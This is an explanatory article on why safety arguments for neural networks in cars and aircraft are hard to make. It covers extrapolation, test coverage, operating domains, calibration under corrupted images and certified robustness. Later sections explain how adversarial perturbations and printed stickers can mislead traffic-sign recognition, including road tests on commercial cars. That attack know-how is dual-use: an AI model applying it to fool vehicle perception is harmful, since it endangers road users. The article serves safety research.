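# Unbounded uncertainty in neural networks and undefined behaviour near tested conditions: safety arguments for autonomous vehicles and aircraft

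## Background: what is known about a neural network's behaviour, and where that knowledge ends

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Developers collect examples, each pairing an input with the output they want, and run an algorithm that gradually changes the weights until the function roughly reproduces the examples. Carmakers use neural networks to find vehicles, people and signs in camera images, and aerospace researchers are developing them for tasks such as locating the runway during a landing. A part of a system made this way is called a learned component, because its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by engineers.

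Developers can train and test a learned component on only a small share of the inputs it may receive in service. To call a car or an aircraft safe, they must therefore justify claims about the component's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.

### From input to output

A camera image reaches the network as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, becomes 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds the results in many different combinations and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output, using its own weights.

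A network that sorts images into categories ends with one raw score per category. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, give the usual final step, called softmax, which turns the raw scores a into numbers that look like probabilities:

p(c) = exp(a_c) / Σ exp(a_k), with the sum running over all categories k.

Suppose the categories are car, pedestrian and bicycle, and the raw scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Softmax converts these to 66%, 24% and 10%. The percentages always add up to 100%, whatever the picture shows. A photograph of a sofa would also get three percentages, and one category would still rank highest. The calculation has no step for rejecting an input unless engineers add one.

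A neural network's output for an unfamiliar input depends on the shape of the function it has learned. The graph of a ReLU network consists of flat facets joined at creases. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the range of the training data, the output quickly approaches a straight line along any line away from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks under an idealised kind of training, and experiments in the same paper found the pattern at other depths and widths. For example, suppose a network has learned to square numbers between −1 and 1. If it continues at the slope of x² at the edge, which is 2, its output for 3 will be about 5 instead of 9, and nothing in the output will mark it as a guess. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network that uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and found that its output grew without limit in both directions,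 even though a single GELU unit flattens out to zero on one side.

A learned component's behaviour is undefined for an input or condition when no requirement, training data or test establishes what the component should or will do. The network still produces an output, ordinarily the same one each time for the same input. The well-defined region is the set of inputs or conditions for which somebody has specified the required behaviour and has evidence that the component meets it.

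### Written requirements and training examples

Conventional safety software starts from written requirements. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that ISO 26262, a functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that engineers specify each component's behaviour fully and check every refinement of the design against its specification. If the rule is "brake if the obstacle is closer than 40 metres", the program contains a comparison with the number 40. A reviewer who has tested it at 30 and 31 metres can read the code and see that 30.5 follows the same branch, so the two tests represent a whole range of inputs. Conventional programs, like neural networks, are not tested exhaustively and have bugs at untested inputs, but a reviewer can check each branch against a requirement and see from the code which inputs the program treats alike. A reviewer of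 a neural network has no requirement to check its millions of weights against, and cannot read from them which inputs the network treats alike.

Engineers cannot write a complete specification for many of the tasks they give to neural networks. Salay and colleagues use the example of recognising a pedestrian. They suggest that a partial specification could require a height below nine feet, which would filter out some false detections, but there is evidence that rules alone cannot capture human categories of this kind. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) traces the same difficulty to the data, because an image is a set of pixel values and "pedestrian" is not a property of any of them.

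A neural network's training examples take the place of a specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that such a specification will always be incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should produce an output between theirs.

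Researchers can measure how much a network's behaviour varies when its training examples stay the same. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on the same photographs. They differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs the networks were almost equally accurate, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

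The lower average could simply mean that pixelated pictures are harder. The wider spread is more informative, because it shows that an arbitrary choice of seed determined what the network would do with such pictures where the data and the standard test had not. In another collection, of everyday objects in varied settings, pairs of the networks disagreed on about half the pictures, compared with a quarter for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that disagreement arose because the networks made more mistakes overall on this collection.

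### Operating domains and safety cases

Developers narrow the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they design a system to work. For a road vehicle, these can include kinds of road, weather, speeds and times of day; for an aircraft, they can include the runways it may approach. The idea comes from driving automation, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since adapted it to individual AI components, according to Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. An ODD is usually described as a space of parameters, such as rainfall or visibility, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) treats any such description as an approximation of the real conditions.

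An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a system is meant to operate, and it can be much larger than the region where the network's behaviour is well defined. A foggy motorway at dawn may fit the ODD even though the training set contains no images of one. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation, so testers aim to cover the essential scenarios. The National Academies point out that a system on public roads will encounter new kinds of objects even within its ODD.

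*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates two conditions on an input. It should fall within the component's defined input space (in-ODD), and it should fit the distribution that the developers considered during training (in-distribution). An input can meet both conditions and still produce a wrong output. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, note that a network can fail on inputs that resemble its training data and succeed on inputs that don't.

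Developers must defend their claims about a system's behaviour in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A UN forum has built its first global rules for driverless vehicles around the safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The argument starts from a top claim, for example that a car will strike pedestrians within its ODD less often than some stated rate. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones and support each with evidence from test results, design analyses and records from the road.

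According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, a safety argument can be weak in its description of the context, its evidence, or its inference from the evidence to the claim. The inference deserves particular suspicion when the system has a learned component. Even if the test report is accurate, the argument fails if its claim extends to inputs between or beyond those tested.

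### Two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, explain the difference with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer who records the planets' positions often enough can estimate how likely each planet is to be in a given region of space. In that model, a planet's position at any particular moment is still a matter of chance, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the estimated probabilities and the true ones, and it shrinks as the observer records more positions.

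A model of two orbiting planets is wrong if a third planet disturbs their orbits. Gansch and Adee, of the car-parts maker Bosch, call this ontological uncertainty because the observer did not know that anything was missing from the model. Earlier work recognised only aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and Gansch and Adee concede that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. They keep ontological uncertainty as a separate kind because it needs different remedies. More records of two planets do not reveal a third, and a car company may learn of an unforeseen kind of road user only by watching its vehicles in the field.

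The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty affects how to read a network's percentages. A dim shape 100 metres away in the rain creates aleatoric uncertainty because the image holds too little information, and a better camera or a closer approach would help. A shortage of training pictures of people in wheelchairs creates epistemic uncertainty, which more pictures would reduce. The National Academies treat a classifier's output probabilities on held-out data as estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, and recommend other methods for epistemic uncertainty, such as comparing an ensemble of several networks. A softmax output of 99% is therefore no evidence that the training data contained anything like the present input. Developers can check calibration, the agreement between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right, only on data they have.

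### What a passed test implies about its neighbours

Consider a network with a single input, the distance to an obstacle in metres, and a single output, a braking demand between 0 and 1. The requirement is a demand of at least 0.5 whenever the obstacle is closer than 40 metres. Testers try every whole metre from 0 to 40, and the network returns 0.8 each time. At 30.5 metres it could still return zero. Three ReLU units are enough to make the hole:

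f(x) = 0.8 − 8 × [ReLU(x − 30.4) − 2 ReLU(x − 30.5) + ReLU(x − 30.6)]

All 41 tests pass. At 30 metres the bracket is zero and the output is 0.8. At 30.5 the bracket is 0.1 and the output is 0. At 31 the three terms cancel (0.6 − 1.0 + 0.4) and the output is 0.8 again.

The hole can hide between two tests because the function is steep there, falling by 0.8 within ten centimetres. A limit on steepness would rule it out. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

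|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y|.

In words, the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If L is known, each test therefore also covers the inputs near it. The tests above left a margin of 0.3 between the output of 0.8 and the required 0.5, so the output cannot fall below the requirement within 0.3/L metres of a tested point. If L is 0.1 per metre, that radius is 3 metres and seven well-placed tests cover the whole 40 metres. If L is 8, as in the function with the hole, the radius is 3.75 centimetres and the same stretch needs 534 tests. If L is unknown, so is the radius, and no number of passed tests can rule out a failure between the tested points. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) applies the same reasoning to image classifiers, using results on a finite grid of points to bound the output over the whole input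 space, provided that the network is Lipschitz continuous.

If none of a classifier's raw scores can change by more than L per unit change in the input, and the highest score at a given input leads the next by m, then the winning category cannot change within a distance of m/(2L) of that input.

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant L because it consists of finitely many linear pieces. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known, so researchers bound it from above and below. Multiplying the greatest amplification each layer can produce gives a provable upper bound, and the steepest slope at data points gives a lower bound. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed both bounds for ResNet-50 and found them about 40 orders of magnitude apart.

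They make a good case that the true value is near the lower figure. In a toy problem with two inputs, small enough to sample a million points across the whole domain, the training data gave a steepest slope of 136, the dense sample 144 and the layer-by-layer product 389. This is reassuring about how networks usually behave, but it is not a proof, because a slope measured at sample points shows only that the function is at least that steep somewhere. A sample taken at whole metres, for example, would miss the ten-centimetre fall in the braking example.

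Another approach is to enforce a limit on the slope during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained two small image classifiers that both reached 45% accuracy, one with an upper limit of 15.2 on its slope and the other with a limit of 7,618.8. The first kept more of its accuracy when the experimenters altered the images slightly to mislead it. The tighter limit did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images in this comparison, though 45% is low for a task with ten categories.

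A larger network, a language model with 145 million weights, reached 21% accuracy on internet text when the limit on its slope was kept below 10, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required raising the limit to 10^264. This figure is an upper bound rather than a measured slope, and the network's small internal values suggest that it operates far from the worst case. But the bound is useless as a guarantee, because dividing any realistic margin by 10^264 leaves a neighbourhood of practically zero size.

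### Counting the test points

Even when L is known and modest, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At 100 values per input, one input needs 100 tests, two need 10,000, and five need 10^10. At a thousand tests a second, five inputs would take about 116 days and six would take 32 years. The greatest possible distance from a point to the nearest test also grows, from half a grid step with one input to about 1.12 steps with five.

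*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) counts Δⁿ points in a grid with Δ values for each of n inputs. A grid with 100 values for each of the 150,528 numbers in a small photograph would have 10^301,056 points. Even with only two values each, fully dark and fully bright, it would have about 10^45,313.

The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs when the samples are random. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) derives a guarantee over a whole region from N random samples, given a known limit on the slope. Its error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. Halving the error takes 8 times as many samples with one input and 128 times as many with five.

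Almost all of those 10^301,056 pictures are noise that no camera would record, so the count overstates the task. Testers can divide up the road conditions instead of the pixel values. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) consider describing the operating context by n features, which gives 2ⁿ cells to sample from. Thirty yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness or a wet surface, make about a billion cells. They consider this impractical for many interesting contexts, although they cite approximations that make it feasible in some practical applications. Each cell also still contains many different images, and a test on one image carries over to another only if the two are similar in ways that affect the network's output.

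### Two meanings of "near"

The Lipschitz condition measures distance between the network's numerical inputs, whereas an ODD describes conditions in words. An open lane and the same lane with a barrier across it differ by a single entry in such a description. The numerical distance between the two can't be read from the description, but it can be estimated.

The distance between two versions of the 224 by 224 picture, with values scaled from 0 to 1, is usually measured as the square root of the sum of squared differences. A barrier that fills a patch of 20 by 20 pixels changes 1,200 numbers, and if each changes by 0.5, the picture moves a distance of about 17. Brightening the whole scene by 0.1 without the barrier, as when a cloud passes, changes all 150,528 numbers and moves the picture about 39. The picture of the open lane is therefore closer to the picture with the barrier than to a slightly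 brighter picture of the same open lane. Yet the car should drive on when the light changes and must not when the barrier appears. A limit on the network's slope guarantees a stable output, which helps only where the correct output is also stable.

In their 2024 SAFECOMP position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that the mismatch undermines current safety practice. Engineers have long certified physical parts for conditions such as a temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when a part leaves that range. Standards for autonomous systems apply the same idea to learned components through the ODD. But people write the ODD from their own understanding of what varies and what is difficult, while the network's operating domain is, in Ryan and McDermid's words, "based on numerical data arrays". Fog and rain make driving harder for people but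 may not affect an image classifier in the same way. Conversely, YOLO v5, a widely used object detector, mistook street art on a building for a bus. Ryan and McDermid conclude that testing organised around the human description will produce false confidence, and that adding conditions to the description or pictures to the training set will at best "plug a few more holes".

The position paper offers one photograph and no experiment, so it shows that the two domains can differ but not how often they do. Dario and colleagues also find that system-level ODD boundaries do not always match the boundaries that matter in the data. The National Academies describe a classifier that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background. For that classifier, a dog in snow may be close to the bears, although a person describing the task would not mention snow.

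Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers probe the trained network to find the domain in which it works, and design monitors and other safeguards for the gaps. They are unsure how feasible this is. Engineers would have to translate findings about the network's numerical values back into conditions that a safety engineer can reason about. Retraining adds to the work because the new version of the network may have different gaps, and the safeguards would then need revision.

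## Image and traffic sign recognition: small changes and misplaced confidence

Gaps in a network's well-defined region would matter less if its output gave a warning near them. A car could then slow down or fall back on its map when it got such a warning about a sign. Image classifiers already output a softmax confidence, which looks suited to this purpose. It is the highest of the percentages that softmax produces, such as the 66% for "car" in the earlier example. Researchers have spent about a decade comparing this confidence with networks' actual accuracy, first on ordinary photographs and then on photographs that they had blurred, darkened or covered with artificial snow.

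### Confidence and calibration error

If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of the images that receive 80% confidence have the correct label. The usual measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort N labelled images into groups by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_s / N) × |acc(s) − conf(s)|,

where n_s is the number of images in group s, acc(s) is the share of them that the network classifies correctly, and conf(s) is their average confidence. An invented test of a sign classifier on 1,000 photographs shows the arithmetic:

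| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Correct | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 95% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 76% | 4 | 0.8 |
| Below 70% | 100 | 55% | 51% | 4 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to a low ECE of 2.6%, but the first row contains 35 wrong answers. If those were the only night photographs in the row, the network would be wrong about every one of them at around 97% confidence, and the ECE would be the same. Calibration describes a collection of images, so a good result applies only to collections with a similar mix.

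### Corrupted photographs: the 2019 benchmark

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that advances in network design had reduced classification errors while making calibration worse. It recommended temperature scaling, a simple repair in which engineers divide all the raw scores by one constant, T, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the raw scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 1.0, 0.5 and 0.05, and the top percentage falls from 66% to 50%. The ranking stays the same, so accuracy does too. Engineers choose the T that best fits labelled images kept out of training.

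Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether this repair still works when the images change. They trained classifiers on two standard collections of clean photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet (a thousand). They then altered the test photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity, and kept the correct labels the same. Ideally, a network's confidence would fall by as much as its accuracy did as the corruption grew.

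The comparison included several ways of estimating uncertainty. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages the results of many passes over the same image. The ensemble averages the outputs of ten networks that started from different random weights. The table gives the ECE across all 80 combinations of corruption and intensity. The median is the middle value, and a quarter of the combinations had a worse ECE than the upper quartile.

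| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10.2% | 16.4% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 12.9% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| Dropout | 4.3% | 10.9% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.2% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 11.0% |

Accuracy and calibration both worsened with every method as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly corrupted photographs. On heavily corrupted ones it was still better than no adjustment, but its calibration error rose steeply. In a separate test on predicting ad clicks, it made calibration worse, with a median ECE of 11.3% against 9.7% for the unadjusted network.

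The cause is that engineers fit T, a single number, to clean images and then apply it to every image. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 85% on clean photographs. A suitable T lowers the average confidence to 85%. If heavy blur then cuts the accuracy to 50% while the adjusted confidence falls only to 70%, the confidence is 20 points too high, because T corrects only for the overconfidence measured on clean images.

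An ensemble can lower its confidence somewhat on unfamiliar images. Its members all fit the same training examples, so they tend to agree on images similar to those. On unfamiliar images, each member's answer depends more on its random start, as it did for the 50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues, and the disagreement lowers the average confidence. Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit, whereas doubling the number of filters in a single network gave none. But members can also agree on a wrong answer. When classifiers trained on handwritten digits received images from an unrelated collection, most of the methods gave highly confident answers.

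### What newer networks have improved

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some of the newest model families of the time were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three later classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, with three older designs. On clean ImageNet photographs, the later ones tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, mostly because its confidence was too low. The Vision Transformer, an older network, had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8%.

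As image corruption increased, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the later networks fell. On a new set of photographs that other researchers had collected using ImageNet's original procedure, the later networks' ECE also fell, by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Part of the later networks' improvement arises because a shift in the images generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, which can offset a network's initial underconfidence.

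This explains why recalibration can make a network's confidence less accurate on corrupted images. Temperature scaling on clean images removes the underconfidence that had helped offset overconfidence on corrupted ones. At the two highest levels of corruption, EVA's ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with scaling than without it, although a test on clean images alone would have shown an improvement.

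Carmakers may not see the same improvement. When Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt and BEiT to a small medical collection of skin photographs, calibration error again rose along with classification error. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures rather than to the design of the networks. A general network adapted to roadside images from one camera may be closer to the medical case than to ImageNet.

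The largest of these comparisons had more encouraging results for adapted networks. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or a different location for wildlife cameras. Networks adapted from foundation models, which developers pretrain on very large general collections, were consistently better calibrated after a shift than networks trained from scratch. Ensembles of adapted networks did best. The two studies are compatible, since a network can have a lower calibration error than others and still get worse as conditions change. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that methods that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on ordinary ones, so a developer may have to choose which to prioritise.

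Ensembles have kept their advantage in newer work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks for satellite images, reports results for both ensembles and temperature scaling on five models. At the highest severity of corruption, ensembles reduced the ECE of all five models by 0.7 to 18.2 percentage points, while temperature scaling increased it for four.

Confidence is still unreliable when inputs differ severely from the training data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% for unadjusted networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches of the same objects. The paper's method often reduced the error to below 15%, which is still too high to treat the confidence as a probability.

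A related problem affects networks that reconstruct the three-dimensional shape of a scene from images, a task closer to driving than classifying photographs is. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven of these networks on 13 datasets. Within an image, points with lower confidence tended to have larger errors. But the networks were overconfident wherever the audit could compare their output with the truth, and most overconfident where their confidence was highest. A correction with two constants removed most of the overconfidence for each dataset as a whole but not for single scenes, so confidence could still be too high in the scene a car is driving through.

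### Traffic signs in rain and images in low light

In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on traffic signs. They trained a small network on 19,610 clear pictures of 14 kinds of sign and tested it on pictures with five levels of snow or rain. In the heaviest rain, its accuracy fell to 57.9% and its expected calibration error (ECE) exceeded 30%. When they added artificial weather of the same maximum severity to the training pictures, the best method raised accuracy to 62.8% and cut the ECE to 20.6%.

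The same method did better when the artificial rain in training was milder. A network trained with level 2 rain reached 70.2% accuracy at level 5, beating every network trained with level 5 rain. This did not happen with snow. The network had only four layers and the pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a modern car would perform. The more important finding is that training on the worst condition is not always the best preparation for it.

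Larger datasets and networks have helped with traffic sign recognition. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million images in 454 categories from around the world. They tested how well networks recognise rare signs and signs from datasets and regions left out of training. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, performed strongly on both. However, developers usually adapt CLIP to their own task, and *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) found that this generally makes it more accurate but also distorts its confidence, usually by making it too high.

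A model's confidence can also stay high while its accuracy collapses within a narrow range of conditions. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models that answer written questions about pictures. The models had to choose which of four dishes appeared in darkened photographs of food. One of them, Qwen2-VL, was right 99% of the time on the original photographs, 92% at 30% of the original brightness, and 22% at 15% brightness, which is slightly worse than guessing. At 15% brightness, the average probability it gave the words in its answers was less than six percentage points lower than on the originals.

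A tester who stopped at 30% brightness would have seen little reason for concern. Down to that level, the model's probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones well, so a confidence threshold would have passed its tests too. Temperature scaling on bright photographs made the failure worse, raising the ECE in the darkest condition from 65.0% to 75.6%. With 100 photographs per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall from 92 correct answers to 22 is far too large to be chance. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately before the picture reaches the model.

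### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

The experiments do not show whether overconfidence is a defect of particular training runs or follows from the way networks work. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that overconfidence far from the training data follows from the way ReLU networks work.

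Multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α moves it away from the origin along a straight line. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the moving input must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each category's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two categories tie for the highest rate, one score's lead over the others grows without limit, and softmax turns that lead into a percentage approaching 100.

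Suppose that in the last region the scores for car, pedestrian and bicycle are 0.3α, 0.2α and 0.1α. At α = 10 the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the confidence in "car" is 67%. The confidence rises to 99.3% at α = 50 and 99.995% at α = 100, although the input has not become any more like a car. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because with T = 2 the confidence reaches the same percentages at twice the value of α.

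The theorem requires that no two categories have identical slopes in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider very likely for any normally trained network. A more important limit for cameras is that the theorem does not apply directly to images, which occupy a bounded space because multiplying an image by α brightens it and no pixel can be brighter than white. The theorem also concerns inputs far from the data, so it does not predict how a network will classify a stop sign seen through light fog, which is a nearby input.

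Some kinds of classifier do not become overconfident far from their training examples. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade with distance from those examples, approaches equal percentages for all categories as that distance grows. For image networks, they proposed adding pictures of random noise to the training set and penalising confident answers to them. The simplest version lowered confidence on the noise pictures but not on some very similar ones. They therefore had to search near each noise picture for the image that drew the most confident answer, and train on that as well.

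### Why a tiny change can flip an answer

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. The altered picture can look identical to the original. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offered an explanation that requires only a linear score and a large number of input values, such as pixels.

Let the score S be the sum of the inputs x_i, each multiplied by a weight w_i, and suppose that the answer is "stop sign" when S is positive and "speed limit" when it is negative. If every input changes by at most ε, the greatest possible effect comes from lowering the inputs with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

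ε × Σ |w_i|.

Suppose a 224 by 224 picture has 150,528 inputs, each weight has an absolute value of 0.01, and ε is 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels and too small a change for a person to see. Each product changes by about 0.00004, and over all the inputs these changes add up to 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A picture that began with a score of 4 (98% confidence in "stop sign") ends at −1.9 (87% confidence in "speed limit").

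If each input instead moves up or down by the same amount at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. The coordinated change is 388 times as large. Testers who added random noise of this strength to the picture would in practice never see the answer flip.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the points where a deep network's function changes slope between a picture and its adversarial version. It found more of them in the adversarial direction than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the picture. The weighted-sum calculation above therefore does not fully explain deep networks, but it does show that even a simple classifier's function can be steep in one direction and almost flat in nearly all the others.

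### What certified robustness proves

A certificate of robustness is a proof that a classifier's predicted class stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. The Lipschitz limits described earlier can provide such proofs, but are usually too loose for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained useful certificates for full-size ImageNet images without knowledge of the network's internal structure.

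Randomised smoothing replaces the original classifier with a vote. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading category wins with probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, then the answer is constant within the radius

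R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when the votes are 90% to 10%, and 1.16 when they are 99% to 1%. The radius is measured using the same distance used earlier to compare pictures, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

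The ImageNet results show how much the method reduced accuracy. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images for which the answer was correct and provably stayed the same for any change to the image within the radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

For comparison, the ordinary networks of D'Amour and colleagues averaged 75.9% accuracy on standard test photographs. Larger radii need stronger noise, which hides details the classifier would otherwise use.

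Certification also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system has to estimate it from a sample of votes and allow for sampling error. Suppose the network gives every noisy copy the same answer, σ is 0.5, and the certificate must hold with 99.9% statistical confidence. The certified radius is then 0.75 with a hundred copies, 1.23 with a thousand and 1.60 with ten thousand. For a camera that produces 30 images a second, using a thousand copies of each image requires 30,000 runs of the network every second.

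Changing every input by one brightness step, which flipped the linear score above, moves a picture by 1.52. For 19% of the test pictures, the certificates for radius 2.0 prove that such a change cannot flip the answer, which no amount of ordinary testing could prove. But brightening the whole scene by a tenth moves the picture by about 39, far beyond any radius in the table. The certificate also proves only that the answer stays the same within the radius. On a new picture from the road, which nobody has labelled, that answer may be wrong.

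### Altered signs and commercial cars

Laboratory attacks usually target a network that the researchers can inspect, using one image at a time. The networks in commercial cars are closed to public inspection and process many images of each sign as the car approaches. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an early success under these conditions, in which printed signs consistently misled one commercial system in real driving.

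Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference. They tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods for designing stickers that stop a network from detecting a sign, using two publicly available networks. They then drove the cars past stop signs and 25 mph signs and noted whether the dashboard displayed the sign when it should.

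Without stickers, every car recognised the signs it was built to recognise in all three runs. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and network used to design the stickers. In the other two, they made the same car miss a stop sign in all three runs. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks tested on networks they were not designed for. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier papers generally counted single images, while Wang and colleagues counted a car's whole approach to a sign.

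One possible reason for the difference is that some cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack succeeds with probability f in each of m separate periods, its overall chance of success is f^m. An attack that makes the car register a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, so its chance is 1 − (1 − f)^m. With f = 50% and five periods, the chances are about 3% for hiding a sign and 97% for creating a false one.

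The memory therefore protects against missed signs but makes false ones last longer. When Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements on six research networks, the average success rate of the hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. One published method of creating false signs had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on the same networks.

Memory cannot fully explain the road results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that failed had it. The mismatch between the networks used to design the stickers and the unknown networks in the cars probably also contributed. No one outside the companies can tell which design choice made one car's stop sign detection vulnerable but not its speed limit detection.

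The multiplication also assumes that success in one period is independent of success in the next. That may be reasonable for a sticker whose effect varies with distance and angle. It is much less reasonable for snow on a sign or dirt on the camera, which can spoil every image taken during the approach. Later attempts to recognise the sign then help far less than the formula would predict.

The 28 failed combinations are weaker evidence for a safety argument than they appear. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. All the tests took place on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph, so they show only how those cars handled those stickers in good light. They did not cover rain, darkness or ordinary driving speeds.

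### Are worst-case inputs too rare to matter?

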